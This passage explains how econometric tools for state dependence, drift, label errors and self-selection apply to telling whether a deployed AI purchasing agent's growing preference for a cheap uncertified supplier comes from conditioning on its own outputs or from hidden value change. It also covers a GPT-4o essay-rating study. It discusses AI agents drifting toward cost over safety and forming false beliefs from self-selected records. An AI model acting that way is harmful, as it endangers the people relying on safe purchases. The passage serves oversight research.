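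A copy that never switches supplier drops out of fixed-effects estimation, because a more extreme baseline always fits its choices better. If 10% of orders were cheap, about 35% of copies would have no cheap orders in their first ten. Pigini and colleagues keep more of the data by sorting individuals into a few groups and estimating one baseline per group. In their simulations, a corrected version of this estimator was no more biased than corrected versions of the usual fixed-effects estimator, provided a few groups captured the differences well.

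### Cancelling the baselines

Another approach avoids estimating the baselines at all. Write 0 for a certified order and 1 for a cheap one, keep prices constant, and compare copies whose first four orders were 0011 with copies whose first four were 0101. Both logs begin with a certified order, end with a cheap one and contain two cheap orders. In both, two of the last three choices follow a certified order and one follows a cheap order. Everything that involves $\alpha_i$ therefore cancels, and the model gives

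$$\frac{P(0011)}{P(0101)} = e^{\beta}.$$

If past choices have no effect, the two patterns should be equally common, however much the copies differ. For each of the 200 copies above, each pattern has a probability of 0.0256, so the method correctly gives $\beta = 0$. If 0011 were three times as common as 0101, $\beta$ would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. However, the method leaves most of the data unused. In this example, only about 10% of four-order logs match one of these patterns or their mirror images, 1100 and 1010.

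The cancellation fails when prices change. In 2000, Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou got around this by comparing only individuals whose outside influences were the same between certain periods. Prices that move a little every day almost never match exactly, so analysts have to use near matches, and their estimates become precise only slowly as the data grow. A company that runs its own test can avoid this problem by holding prices fixed.

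*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) extends the idea to choices between several options without requiring prices to match. It compares the standard model with an altered one that assigns the same choices to different periods but keeps each period's prices and previous choice. A person's lasting tastes make the same total contribution whatever the order of the choices, so they cancel from the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The method needs at least three choices after the first one.

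They tested it on 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019, in five categories such as cola and citrus. In 59% of cases, a household bought from the same category as last time. In a model that controlled for prices, income, household size and race, but not for hidden tastes, the estimated effect of the previous purchase was between 1.5 and 2.5, depending on the category. When they allowed each household to have its own lasting tastes, the estimate fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. For cola, a previous purchase multiplied the odds of another by about 1.15 in the second model, compared with 4.6 in the first. The estimated effect of price stayed at about −0.11.

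The correction might be smaller for AI agents, because copies with the same weights and instructions should differ from each other much less than households do. It would matter more for logs that combine several models, prompts or customers. The method also requires that past choices don't affect later prices or other recorded conditions. One household's shopping is unlikely to change the price of cola, but a supplier might well offer an agent a discount after a few large orders.

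### Telling habit from drift

These comparisons remove lasting differences, but drift can still bias them. Suppose past orders have no effect, but a hidden influence raises every copy's rate of cheap orders from 10% to 60% between the second order and the third. The pattern 0011 then has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or about 0.29, while 0101 has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or about 0.02. The first is 13.5 times as common, which gives $\beta \approx 2.6$. The company would wrongly conclude that past orders had a strong effect.

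A separate term for each date could account for drift that affects every copy at once, but not for drift that reaches different copies at different times. Economists often handle the second kind by assuming that unrecorded influences fade at a steady rate, as in Heckman's preferred model. The answer then depends partly on whether that assumption is right.

Chamberlain's work on panel data suggests a test that relies less on the exact form of the drift. Keane and Sauer (2007) summarise the logic in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*. If past choices have no effect, outside influences from earlier periods shouldn't help predict today's choice once the analyst knows today's influences. But an old influence can still affect today's choice through the choices it led to, if those past choices matter.

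For example, suppose the cheap supplier gives a random half of the copies a discount in week 3 and then withdraws it. That week, 60% of those copies order from the cheap supplier, compared with 20% of the rest. In week 5, all the copies face the same prices. If only the 20% baseline has drifted, it should have drifted equally in both groups. If ordering from the cheap supplier in week 3 makes a copy 10 percentage points more likely to do so in week 5, the group that had the discount should be 4 points ahead, because the discount led an extra 40% of that group to order from the cheap supplier in week 3.

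With one week-5 order per copy, a conventional test would need about 1,700 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The test also fails if the old discount directly affects the later choice. This is a particular worry with a language model, whose context may still contain the old price list.

### When the labels contain mistakes

So far, the analyst has known exactly what each individual chose. Surveys can contain errors, though, and Keane and Sauer show that even a few can change the conclusions. They re-examined data on 1,812 married women from 1979 to 1985. Dean Hyslop had analysed the same data in 1999, using a model with lasting differences between women, an effect of the previous year's employment, and unrecorded influences that fade over time. Keane and Sauer extended his model to allow for errors in the survey's record of whether a woman was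 employed.

| Estimate | No allowance for errors | Errors allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the previous year's employment | 1.04 | about 0.73 |
| Share of unexplained variance due to lasting differences | 0.49 | about 0.78 |
| Year-to-year correlation of the fading influences | −0.21 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

Across Keane and Sauer's models, the estimated share of wrong records was only 1.3% to 1.8%. But such errors create switches that never happened. A woman who worked every year appears to have stopped and started again, so lasting differences look less important than they are. Keane and Sauer inferred the error rates from the same data instead of checking individual records, so the rates depend on their model, but they are in the same range as those from another survey, in which interviewers went back to households to check their answers.

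Anyone who uses one language model to label another's outputs faces the same difficulty. The company can read the agent's choice of supplier directly from the order log. But it might also want to know whether the agent puts cost ahead of safety in its explanations, and ask a second model to classify them. Suppose that one copy never does this in 60 orders, and that the second model has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each explanation. There is about a 70% chance that the second model will label at least one explanation as putting cost first. An analyst would then wrongly count the copy among those that switch.

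Errors that persist are worse. In one of Keane and Sauer's models, the survey had a 6.4% chance of wrongly recording a woman who wasn't working as employed if it had recorded her as not working the year before, and a 25% chance if it had recorded her as employed. A labelling model that is shown its own earlier labels could similarly make runs of similar mistakes, which would look like self-conditioning in the agent. To prevent this, the company can have the explanations labelled in shuffled order, each in a fresh context without the earlier labels. It should also have people check a random sample, so that the analysis can use measured error rates instead of assuming that the labels are correct.

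## What can be learned from a record of outputs alone?

Suppose every label is correct and the company can collect order logs from as many copies of its agent as it likes, so it knows how often each possible sequence of orders occurs. Economists call a question *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind, combined with stated assumptions, would single out one answer, and *partially identified* if they would only narrow the answer to a range. Without further assumptions, whether the orders result from self-conditioning or a hidden change in the agent is neither identified nor partially identified, because each explanation fits any set of logs.

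### Why both explanations always fit

As in the habit model, let $x_t$ be 1 for a cheap order and 0 for a certified one. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over sequences of $T$ orders satisfies

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = P(x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This equation holds whatever process produced the orders. An agent with no hidden state could look up its earlier orders each time and pick the cheap supplier with the probability on the right-hand side. Its logs would then follow exactly the distribution on the left, so self-conditioning can produce the same distribution of logs as any hidden drift.

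Suppose that copies start out choosing the cheap supplier 10% of the time, and that at some point a hidden change raises this to 60%. A fifth of the copies have changed by their first order and half by their second, and past orders have no effect. Then 20% of first orders are cheap. The second order is cheap in 47.5% of the copies whose first order was cheap, since those copies are more likely to have changed already, and in about 32% of the others. In a second fleet with no hidden state, the first order could directly affect the second and produce these same three percentages. The two fleets' two-order logs would then have the same distribution.

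A latent state can also mimic self-conditioning. Suppose an agent draws a complete list of $T$ orders from the distribution $P$ before it starts, then works through it. The list is a latent state, and earlier orders have no influence on later ones, because if someone overwrote the fifth order, the sixth would stay as written. Yet the logs still follow $P$, even if the original agent was purely self-conditioning. De Paula and Tamer (2026) use this construction in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, a paper on how to analyse people whose choices are partly random. They show that no finite set of repeated choices can refute the idea that each person's path was fixed in advance.

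To argue from logs for self-conditioning, the company needs an assumption that rules out a purchasing agent carrying a secret list of 1,200 orders. Nobody believes an agent has such a list, but the assumption must also rule out less extreme versions of it, such as a preference that drifts a little every day. The argument is even harder to make if the company has deployed only one copy, because it then has a single sequence and doesn't know the distribution $P$ at all.

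A language model with fixed weights generates text as the chain rule describes, but this does not settle the matter in favour of self-conditioning. The model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, and an order log omits most of that, including prices, messages and the agent's own written reasoning. Anything the log omits can act as the hidden state.

### The Pólya urn

The list of orders is an artificial rival to self-conditioning. A much more natural one exists for a process called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in along with another of the same colour. As before, red stands for a cheap order. The probability of drawing red, red and then black is

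$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}.$$

The sequences red-black-red and black-red-red each have probability $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. In general, a particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order of the colours.

Now replace the urn with a fleet of copies that never learn or change. Each has a constant probability $p$ of a cheap order, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of cheap, cheap, certified is

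$$\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12},$$

and the general formula is the same as the urn's too. This is the case mentioned in the previous section in which complete histories fail. After nine cheap orders in a row, the next is cheap with probability 10/11 in both fleets. In one fleet the nine orders raised the probability, and in the other they only show that the copy probably had a high $p$ from the start.

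Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that this is an instance of a general rule. A sequence is *exchangeable* if the probability of any particular run of outcomes depends on how many there are of each kind and not on their order. De Finetti's theorem states that for every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, there is a distribution $F$ of constant probabilities such that

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p),$$

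where $k$ is the number of ones. Any self-conditioning process with this symmetry therefore has a double in which past outputs do nothing and the copies merely differ. The theorem needs the sequence to be extendable without limit. If a rule forces exactly one of two orders to be cheap, then cheap–certified and certified–cheap each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture of constant probabilities would avoid two cheap orders in a row while making half of all orders cheap.

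Short logs also don't fully determine the distribution $F$. As de Paula and Tamer note, $T$ choices per person determine only the first $T$ moments of $F$, the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^T$. A fleet in which half the copies have $p \approx 0.21$ and half have $p \approx 0.79$ has the same probabilities for its first three orders as the evenly spread fleet. The two fleets first differ at the fourth order, where the probability of four cheap orders in a row is 0.194 in the split fleet and 0.2 in the evenly spread one.

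### When the order of events helps

Bates and Neyman's remedy of following individuals over time works when self-conditioning breaks this symmetry. In Heckman's self-filling urn, a red draw adds a red ball and a black draw adds nothing. If this urn also starts with one ball of each colour, drawing red then black has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac13=\frac16$, while drawing black then red has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac14$. The table compares this urn with the Pólya urn and with a fleet without self-conditioning, in which half the copies choose the cheap supplier with probability 0.34 and the other half with probability 0.74.

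| First two orders | Pólya urn | Self-filling urn | Two fixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, cheap | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cheap, certified | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/24 |
| Certified, cheap | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5/24 |
| Certified, certified | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both the self-filling urn and the two fixed groups, a third of copies place two cheap orders, 5/12 place one and a quarter place none, so these counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The histories differ in when the cheap orders come. Among copies with exactly one cheap order, it comes second in 60% of cases for the self-filling urn and in 50% for the fixed groups. A conventional test would need about 195 such copies, or about 465 copies in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

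One limit of the remedy is that the histories of an agent that behaves like a Pólya urn give no clue to whether its earlier outputs influenced later ones. This also affects a test Heckman suggests for a single person's record, which compares the rate of the event at different stages of life. In a long run, the share of red balls in a Pólya urn settles near a fixed value, and the draws look like tosses of one biased coin. A copy that behaves this way would pass the test even though each of its orders had influenced all the later ones.

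The other limit is that drift can produce the same pattern as lopsided self-conditioning. In the self-filling urn, the overall chance of a cheap order rises from 50% on the first order to 58% on the second. A hidden influence that raised it by the same amount could also make a certified order followed by a cheap one more common than the reverse. This limit matters more for the purchasing agent. The rise from 10% to 60% is evidence against fixed differences between copies, and also against a Pólya urn because it violates exchangeability, but it doesn't favour lopsided self-conditioning over drift.

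De Paula and Tamer reach a similar conclusion about a formal exchangeability test. In their model, each person has a stable probability of making a given choice under each set of conditions, and every choice is an independent draw. Swapping the choices from two periods with the same conditions should therefore leave the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. For the agent, days with the same prices and messages should be interchangeable. If they aren't, the model is wrong, but de Paula and Tamer warn that the rejection alone can't distinguish between an effect of past choices, random influences that linger from one period to the next, and people whose types change. In the company's case, the first would be self-conditioning, the second could be a colleague's message that stays relevant for a few days, and the third would be changed values, so rejecting the model wouldn't rule out either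 manager's theory.

Passing the test would not rule out self-conditioning either. The model assumes that past choices have no effect, so it counts all persistence as lasting differences. For a fleet of Pólya urns, its formula would attribute a third of the variance in orders to lasting differences between copies, even though the copies all started out identical.

### Limiting memory and hidden states

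Assumptions about memory can rule out the artificial rivals. Suppose there are only a few types of copy, each copy keeps its type, and its next order depends only on that type and its last order, by rules that don't change over time. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that six periods can be enough to study such a model without assuming a particular shape for the probabilities.

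The method begins by selecting copies whose first, third and fifth orders all went to the same supplier, such as the certified one. The second, fourth and sixth orders then have the same neighbours in every selected copy. Since each order depends only on the one before it, these three orders are independent of each other within a type, so any correlation among them across copies must come from the types. The company can therefore use them as three separate readings of each copy's type and work out the types' probabilities. For this to succeed with two types, both must sometimes start with a certified order. They must also differ in how likely they are to follow a certified order with a cheap one, and in how likely they are to place one cheap order and then return to the certified supplier.

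*Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Higgins and Jochmans, 2023) found a gap in this result. The method estimates the types' choice rates separately after a certified order and after a cheap one, and labels the types arbitrarily each time. Suppose it finds that after a certified order, one type chooses the cheap supplier 10% of the time and the other 40%, and that after a cheap order the rates are 50% and 80%. If the 10% and 50% rates belong to the same type, a cheap order raises each type's rate by 40 points. If the 10% and 80% rates belong to the same type, a cheap order raises that type's rate by 70 points and the other's by 10.

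Higgins and Jochmans close the gap by also using the moves between cheap and certified orders, and need only four orders per copy. If there are two types, they must differ from each other in how they respond after a certified order and in how they respond after a cheap one, and their first orders must not happen to cancel out the difference. Researchers can use the data to test this requirement. Both types must also be able to switch suppliers in at least one direction. In simulations with 500 individuals observed four times, the average estimate of each transition probability was within a percentage point of the true value, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 6 points.

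Higgins and Jochmans' result is compatible with the mimicry argument because it limits the number of hidden types. With two suppliers and an even number of orders $T$, their method can handle up to $2^{(T-2)/2}$ types, which is 2 for four orders and 16 for ten. Representing an agent that follows a secret list requires one type for every possible list, which is 16 for four orders and 1,024 for ten.

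A type that never changes is a poor model of changed values. In 2012, Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum published a method that allows the hidden state to change, provided that it, too, depends only on the recent past. The purchasing agent might, for example, switch between a thrifty state and a cautious one. Higgins and Jochmans set out what the method requires. Four orders are again enough, but there must be exactly as many hidden states as observable choices, so two suppliers allow only two states. The states must lead to sufficiently different behaviour, and certain moves between suppliers must be possible in every state. The analyst must also know in advance how the states rank, for instance that the thrifty state produces more cheap orders than the cautious one, whatever the last order was. In the example above, this ranking would pair 10% with 50%.

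These methods come closest to what the company wants, since they can separate a change in a hidden state from the effect of the last order. But their assumptions fit a language model poorly, because its context may hold every order since day 1 and there is no reason only the last one should matter. Higgins and Jochmans extend their result for fixed types to a memory of $p$ orders, which requires $3+p$ orders per copy. At 20 orders a day, a one-day memory would require only 23 orders per copy, but there would be over a million possible histories, each with its own probability of a cheap order for each type. The company could make the assumption true by showing the model only its last order, but that agent might never have drifted.

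### How much can the data say without a model?

A different approach keeps the assumptions weak and accepts a range as the answer. It needs a definition of state dependence that doesn't rely on any particular equation. Torgovitsky (2019) provides one in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*. For each copy and each order $t$, let $U_t(1)$ be the choice that the copy would make if someone had set its previous order to cheap, and $U_t(0)$ the choice if someone had set it to certified. These are *potential outcomes*. The log shows only one of them:

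$$x_t = x_{t-1}U_t(1) + (1-x_{t-1})U_t(0).$$

State dependence means that $U_t(0)\neq U_t(1)$. Copies with $U_t(0)=0$ and $U_t(1)=1$ are followers, which repeat their last order whichever it was. Copies with the opposite pattern are contrarians, which always switch. The average effect of the previous choice is the share of followers minus the share of contrarians, so it can be zero even if every copy reacts to its last order. Torgovitsky therefore counts the two groups separately. For an agent that samples its outputs, a definite answer such as $U_t(1)=1$ has to include the result of the random draw. De Paula and Tamer's framework would instead give each copy a probability under each condition, which suits a language model better.

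We can infer only two things from the data alone: a copy that repeated its last order isn't a contrarian, and a copy that switched isn't a follower. In the previous section's fleet of 200 copies, 68% of second orders repeated the first, so followers could make up anything from 0% to 68% of the fleet and contrarians anything from 0% to 32%. The total share of copies whose choice depended on the previous one could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, although the true share was zero. Torgovitsky proves that no dataset can, on its own, reject either the claim that past outcomes have no effect or the claim that they explain all the persistence.

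To narrow the range, he assumes *stationarity*, which in its simplest form means that the mix of followers, contrarians and copies that ignore their last order stays the same over time, though individual copies may change. Suppose the cheap share across a fleet rises from 10% on day 1 to 60% on day 60. Copies that would order cheap regardless of their last order can make up at most 10% of the fleet, or the share on day 1 would have been higher. Copies that would order certified regardless can make up at most 40%, or the share on day 60 would have been lower. So at least half of the copies must be followers or contrarians at any given order.

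That result depends on the mix staying the same, which rules out the rival explanation by assumption, since a hidden drift towards the cheap supplier would change the mix. The assumption may fail even for an agent that is purely self-conditioning. If the whole record matters, as in the habit model described earlier, the growing number of cheap orders makes the agent more likely to order cheap whatever its last order was, and this also changes the mix. Torgovitsky offers a version with potential outcomes for longer sequences of past choices, but it would help only if the company could say how many past orders matter.

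Stationarity is easier to defend for Torgovitsky's own data, which cover 3,435 American men with a high-school education between January 2011 and April 2013. Each man was either employed or looking for work at each of seven points, four months apart. Men who had a job at one point were 46 to 60 percentage points more likely to have one at the next than men who did not. From the data alone, the share of followers could be anywhere from zero to an upper limit of 93–96%, depending on the period. With his added assumptions, Torgovitsky concludes that at least 23% of the unemployed would have had a job if they had been employed four months earlier, and that state dependence accounts for at least 30–40% of the persistence in unemployment. He finds little evidence of state dependence among men with jobs.

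Stronger assumptions can make the range very narrow. In *Bounds on Parameters in Panel Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Honoré and Tamer (2006) studied commonly used models in which the effect of the past is a parameter in an equation. They found that the data are often consistent with more than one value of the parameter, but that in many cases these values are so close together that the difference hardly matters. According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), their bounds also avoid the initial conditions problem, which arises when logs start partway through a run. However, the range is narrow because of the assumed equation, and it would be no use to the company if that equation were wrong.

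*Average and Quantile Effects in Nonseparable Panel Models* (2009) takes an intermediate position. It bounds the average effect of the last choice when individuals differ in both their baselines and how strongly they react, but it leaves out effects of time itself. It mainly assumes that, given a permanent trait and the starting point, current potential outcomes don't depend on the path taken since. Torgovitsky tested this assumption's implications for his data and overwhelmingly rejected them.

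### Outside variation and repeated runs

Prices and other conditions that change for reasons unrelated to the agent can replace some of these assumptions. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that if past choices have no effect, three periods are enough in simple cases to recover the hidden types, as long as the outside conditions take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. If the company sets the conditions at random, it can also measure their immediate effect without a model of the agent.

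Later effects are harder to measure, as *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (2017) explains for studies of how long people take to change state, for example to find a job. Suppose the company wants to know how quickly copies place their first cheap order, and gives a random half of them a discount for one order. In each group, half the copies are easily tempted and have a 90% chance of ordering cheap with the discount and a 50% chance without it. The rest have a 10% chance either way. Among the copies that have not yet ordered cheap after this order, 10% of the discount group and 36% of the other group are easily tempted. On the next order, with no discount for anyone, 14% of the remaining copies in the discount group order cheap, compared with 24% in the other group. The earlier discount seems to discourage cheap orders, although it has no lasting effect on any copy.

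In general, random assignment therefore determines the immediate effect but gives only a range for later ones. The paper's weakest bounds tend to be wide, but they were still informative about the average effect in data from an Illinois experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. The discount test in the previous section avoids this problem because it compares all the copies in each group.

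Repeated runs from the same starting point can rule out the Pólya urn's double, in which the copies' baselines are already spread between 0 and 1 on day 1. If every copy has the same weights, instructions and outside inputs, their baselines can't differ at the start. A difference could still arise soon afterwards. For example, one copy might write a note on its first morning that the budget comes first, and follow it for sixty days. In a log that contains only orders, the note's effect would look like a permanent trait.

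The company can also record the notes. If the weights are fixed and the log contains everything that enters the context, any lasting difference between such copies must have come through their own outputs, because the copies differed at first only through random sampling, and its effects can't persist any other way. This conclusion is much stronger than any that an analysis of orders alone could support, and it depends on knowing how the agent works. It doesn't show whether the orders or the notes were responsible, and it can't explain a rise that all the copies share, which might come from the prices they all saw. It also requires outside inputs that don't react to the agent's orders.

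| Data | Assumptions | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cheap orders per copy | None | Lasting differences or self-conditioning could explain the totals |
| Full order logs | None | Anywhere from none to all of the copies' choices may depend on the last order |
| Full order logs | No hidden drift | If the order of events matters, past orders have an effect; if it doesn't, the question stays open |
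| Four orders per copy | A few fixed types that respond differently; only the last order matters | How each type responds to its last order |
| Four orders per copy | Two hidden states that may change and have a known ranking; only the recent past matters | How often the hidden state changes, and how much the last order matters in each state |
| Logs in which the cheap share rises from 10% to 60% | The mix of responses to the last order stays constant | At least half of the copies' choices depend on the last order |
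| Logs with a randomly assigned discount | The old discount matters only through the orders it led to | Whether those orders affect later ones |
| Complete contexts from copies with identical starts | Fixed weights; identical outside inputs; no other storage | Lasting differences between copies come from their own outputs; a shared rise remains unexplained |

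## How does self-selection distort the evidence?

An order log records what happened with the supplier the agent chose, but not what would have happened with the other one. So the agent's choices determine which outcomes anyone observes, and often which situations it meets next. Economists call the resulting distortion *self-selection*. It can make preferences appear to change when they haven't, or hide a change that has happened.

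### Roy's hunters and Heckman's correction

The economist A. D. Roy described the problem in 1951, using the example of people who can either hunt or fish. If everyone does whichever pays them better, the average income of hunters is a poor guide to what a fisherman would earn by hunting.

Suppose the purchasing agent buys bolts from a cheap supplier and valves from a certified one. Bolts from either supplier fail 1% of the time. Valves fail 8% of the time if they come from the cheap supplier and 2% if they come from the certified one. In the agent's log, 1% of cheap parts fail and 2% of certified ones do, so the cheap supplier looks twice as reliable, although its bolts are no better and its valves fail four times as often. An agent that read this record might conclude that certificates are useless and start buying cheap valves too. Its basic preferences would be the same, but it would have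 formed a false belief from a sample it had selected itself.

In 1979, Heckman published a correction for this kind of bias. A common application is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who work. The method uses two equations, one for selection and one for the outcome. For the agent, let $y_i$ be the saving on order $i$ from buying cheap, which the log shows only if the agent did buy cheap:

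$$\text{order } i \text{ is cheap if } z_i\gamma + v_i > 0, \qquad y_i = x_i\beta + u_i.$$

Here $z_i$ and $x_i$ are recorded influences, such as the type of part, while $v_i$ and $u_i$ stand for everything unrecorded. If the agent picks the cheap supplier when it sees a special offer that the log omits, $v_i$ and $u_i$ are positively correlated, and the savings in the log are larger than the agent would get on a typical order. If $v_i$ and $u_i$ follow a joint normal distribution and $v_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, the average saving among cheap orders is

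$$E[y_i \mid \text{cheap}] = x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(a) = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $u_i$, $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that the order is cheap. The analyst first estimates the selection equation from all the orders, then calculates $\lambda$ for each cheap order and adds it to the outcome regression as an extra variable.

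The correction term depends on how selective the agent is. On day 1, when it buys cheap 10% of the time, $\lambda$ is about 1.75. By day 60, when it buys cheap 60% of the time, $\lambda$ is about 0.64. If $\rho\sigma$ is $5, the savings in the log exceed those on a typical order by about $8.80 on day 1 and about $3.20 on day 60. The average saving per cheap order therefore falls by more than $5 even if the supplier's prices stay the same, because the agent now buys cheap when the offer is ordinary as well as when it is unusually good.

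A credible estimate needs an outside influence that affects the agent's choice but not the outcome. Without one, $\lambda$ is just a curved function of the variables already in the outcome equation. The curve is nearly straight over much of its range, so the regression can barely separate selection from the direct effect of those variables, and the estimate depends on the assumed normal distribution. The company could create an outside influence by randomising which supplier its software lists first. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that product order affects shopping agents' choices, and a supplier's place on the list shouldn't change how much a part costs. A simpler option is to assign the supplier at random for a small share of orders, which would then need no correction.

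### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Choices are also evidence of preferences, so it is hard to test whether choosing changes preferences. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. Ratings of the chosen item tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's preferences, which people relieve by changing them. Others thought people infer what they like from what they have done. Under either explanation, a past choice alters a preference, so an AI agent that worked this way would be self-conditioning and changing its values at the same time.

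Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that the chosen item would gain even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a person may like one of two equally rated items more than the other, and their choice helps to reveal which. Suppose someone gives two options the same rating but truly likes one of them a point more, and it is equally likely to be either. If they choose their favourite 80% of the time, the chosen option is ahead in true liking by an average of

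$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

The first ratings did not show this gap, but a second set, with fresh errors, will show it on average. The chosen option will then appear to gain 0.6 points on the rejected one, although the person likes both as much as before. This false gain depends on how closely choices follow preferences, ranging from zero if people pick at random to a full point if they always pick their favourite. *When Flexibility Is Stable* recounts that critics of Chen and Risen used this to argue that the objection matters less when choices are noisy.

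*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated ten people with fixed preferences rating and choosing among 80 items, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The chosen item's rating clearly rose after difficult choices between equally rated items, but barely rose after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so we can't tell whether the theory is right by finding that pattern in real people.

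Chen and Risen proposed adding a control group that chooses only after giving both sets of ratings. This group's choices can't have affected its ratings, so any gain for the chosen item must be the artefact. Chen and Risen found such a gain. In their first study, choosing after the first rating and before the second had no detectable effect beyond it. In a second study, which made the choice feel more important, the extra effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

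Another solution is to prevent the choice from reflecting any preference. Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would appear on a screen for two milliseconds and asked them to choose one, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters. People's ratings still rose for the destinations they thought they had picked, but not for those a computer picked for them. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes other experiments in which researchers secretly switched the jam that people had chosen in a taste test, and the participants then justified a choice they had never made.

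A third design, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, compares two equally rated items without asking people to choose between them. It pairs one with a better-liked item, so that it is usually rejected, and the other with a less-liked item, so that it is usually chosen. But the researchers' main analysis dropped cases with unexpected choices, and Izuma and Murayama point out that this reintroduces the artefact, because the remaining choices again reveal prior liking. The effect remained when the researchers kept every case. Discarding AI runs that didn't go as planned carries a similar risk.

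Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from designs they considered sound. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of 18 results. On the evidence available in 2013, choosing seemed to change what people like, but less than half as much as psychologists had thought.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 150 conversations, they had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales and told it not to base its answers on the essay. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. GPT-4o's ratings averaged about one standard deviation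 above the control group's after a favourable essay and about one below after a critical one.

A second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Half the prompts for Putin essays told it that it could "freely choose" a side but that the researchers needed more essays of one kind. The other half required a particular side. The difference in ratings between the favourable and critical groups was 2.32 standard deviations with the apparent choice and 1.76 without it. Lehr and colleagues took the larger difference as a sign of something like a human sense of self. To check that the model hadn't simply written better essays when given an apparent choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays. Adjusting for Claude's ratings barely changed the result.

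The experiment largely avoids Chen and Risen's objection. The researchers decided which side each prompt would favour, so the side of the essay reveals little about how GPT-4o would have rated Putin in that conversation without it. They also noticed that GPT-4o's ratings varied between days and accounts, so they ran the conditions in matched sets on the same day and account. Selection could still enter through refusals, because the researchers discarded any conversation in which GPT-4o refused part of the task and started another. If GPT-4o refused to praise Putin in the conversations where it would have rated him lowest, removing them would raise that group's average. But Lehr and colleagues describe refusals as rare. Even if they had discarded the lowest-scoring 5% of conversations, the average would have risen by only about a tenth of the group's standard deviation, far too little to explain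 the result.

Avoiding selection doesn't settle why the ratings moved. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues report that the slant of an essay affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. They also argue that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects without the model needing a sense of self. The prompts in the second study differed in more than the freedom they offered. For example, one version mentioned a shortage of essays, and the other contained the words "I insist". In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

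The essay's effect on the ratings is stronger evidence than the effect of apparent choice. It shows that text GPT-4o had written affected its later answers, which is self-conditioning. But if Cummins et al. are right about authorship, a colleague's list of cheap orders might influence the purchasing agent as much as its own list does.

### When the agent's choices shape its next situation

A supplier that rewards repeat customers could produce the purchasing agent's entire shift. Suppose the agent always picks the cheap supplier for 10% of orders at full price and 70% of orders at a discount. On day 1 there are no discounts. By day 60, five out of every six orders come with one because the agent has bought there before. The overall rate is then

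$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 70\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 10\% = 60\%.$$

The agent's past orders caused this shift through the supplier's prices, not through the model's response to its own record. Clearing the history would make no difference as long as the discounts continued. No orders were discounted on day 1, so to compare discounted orders from day 1 and day 60, the company would have to restart a copy of the agent from day 1 and offer it the discount.

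An agent can also avoid the situations that would correct its mistakes. Suppose 90% of the cheap supplier's parts work, and each copy permanently stops ordering from the supplier if its first part fails. A tenth of the copies that try the supplier will stop, and their later logs will contain no evidence that the failure was bad luck.

### Only surviving runs are visible late

An evaluator who studies the later stages of long tasks sees only the runs that got that far. This selection can make agents seem to improve over time. Suppose 2,000 runs start together. Half are sturdy, with a 1% chance of failing at each step, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance. These chances never change. At the first step, the average failure rate is 5.5%. After 20 steps, about 818 sturdy runs and 122 fragile ones remain. About 8 of the sturdy runs and 12 of the fragile ones will fail at the next step, or roughly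 2.2% of the remaining runs. The average failure rate has more than halved, although no run has improved.

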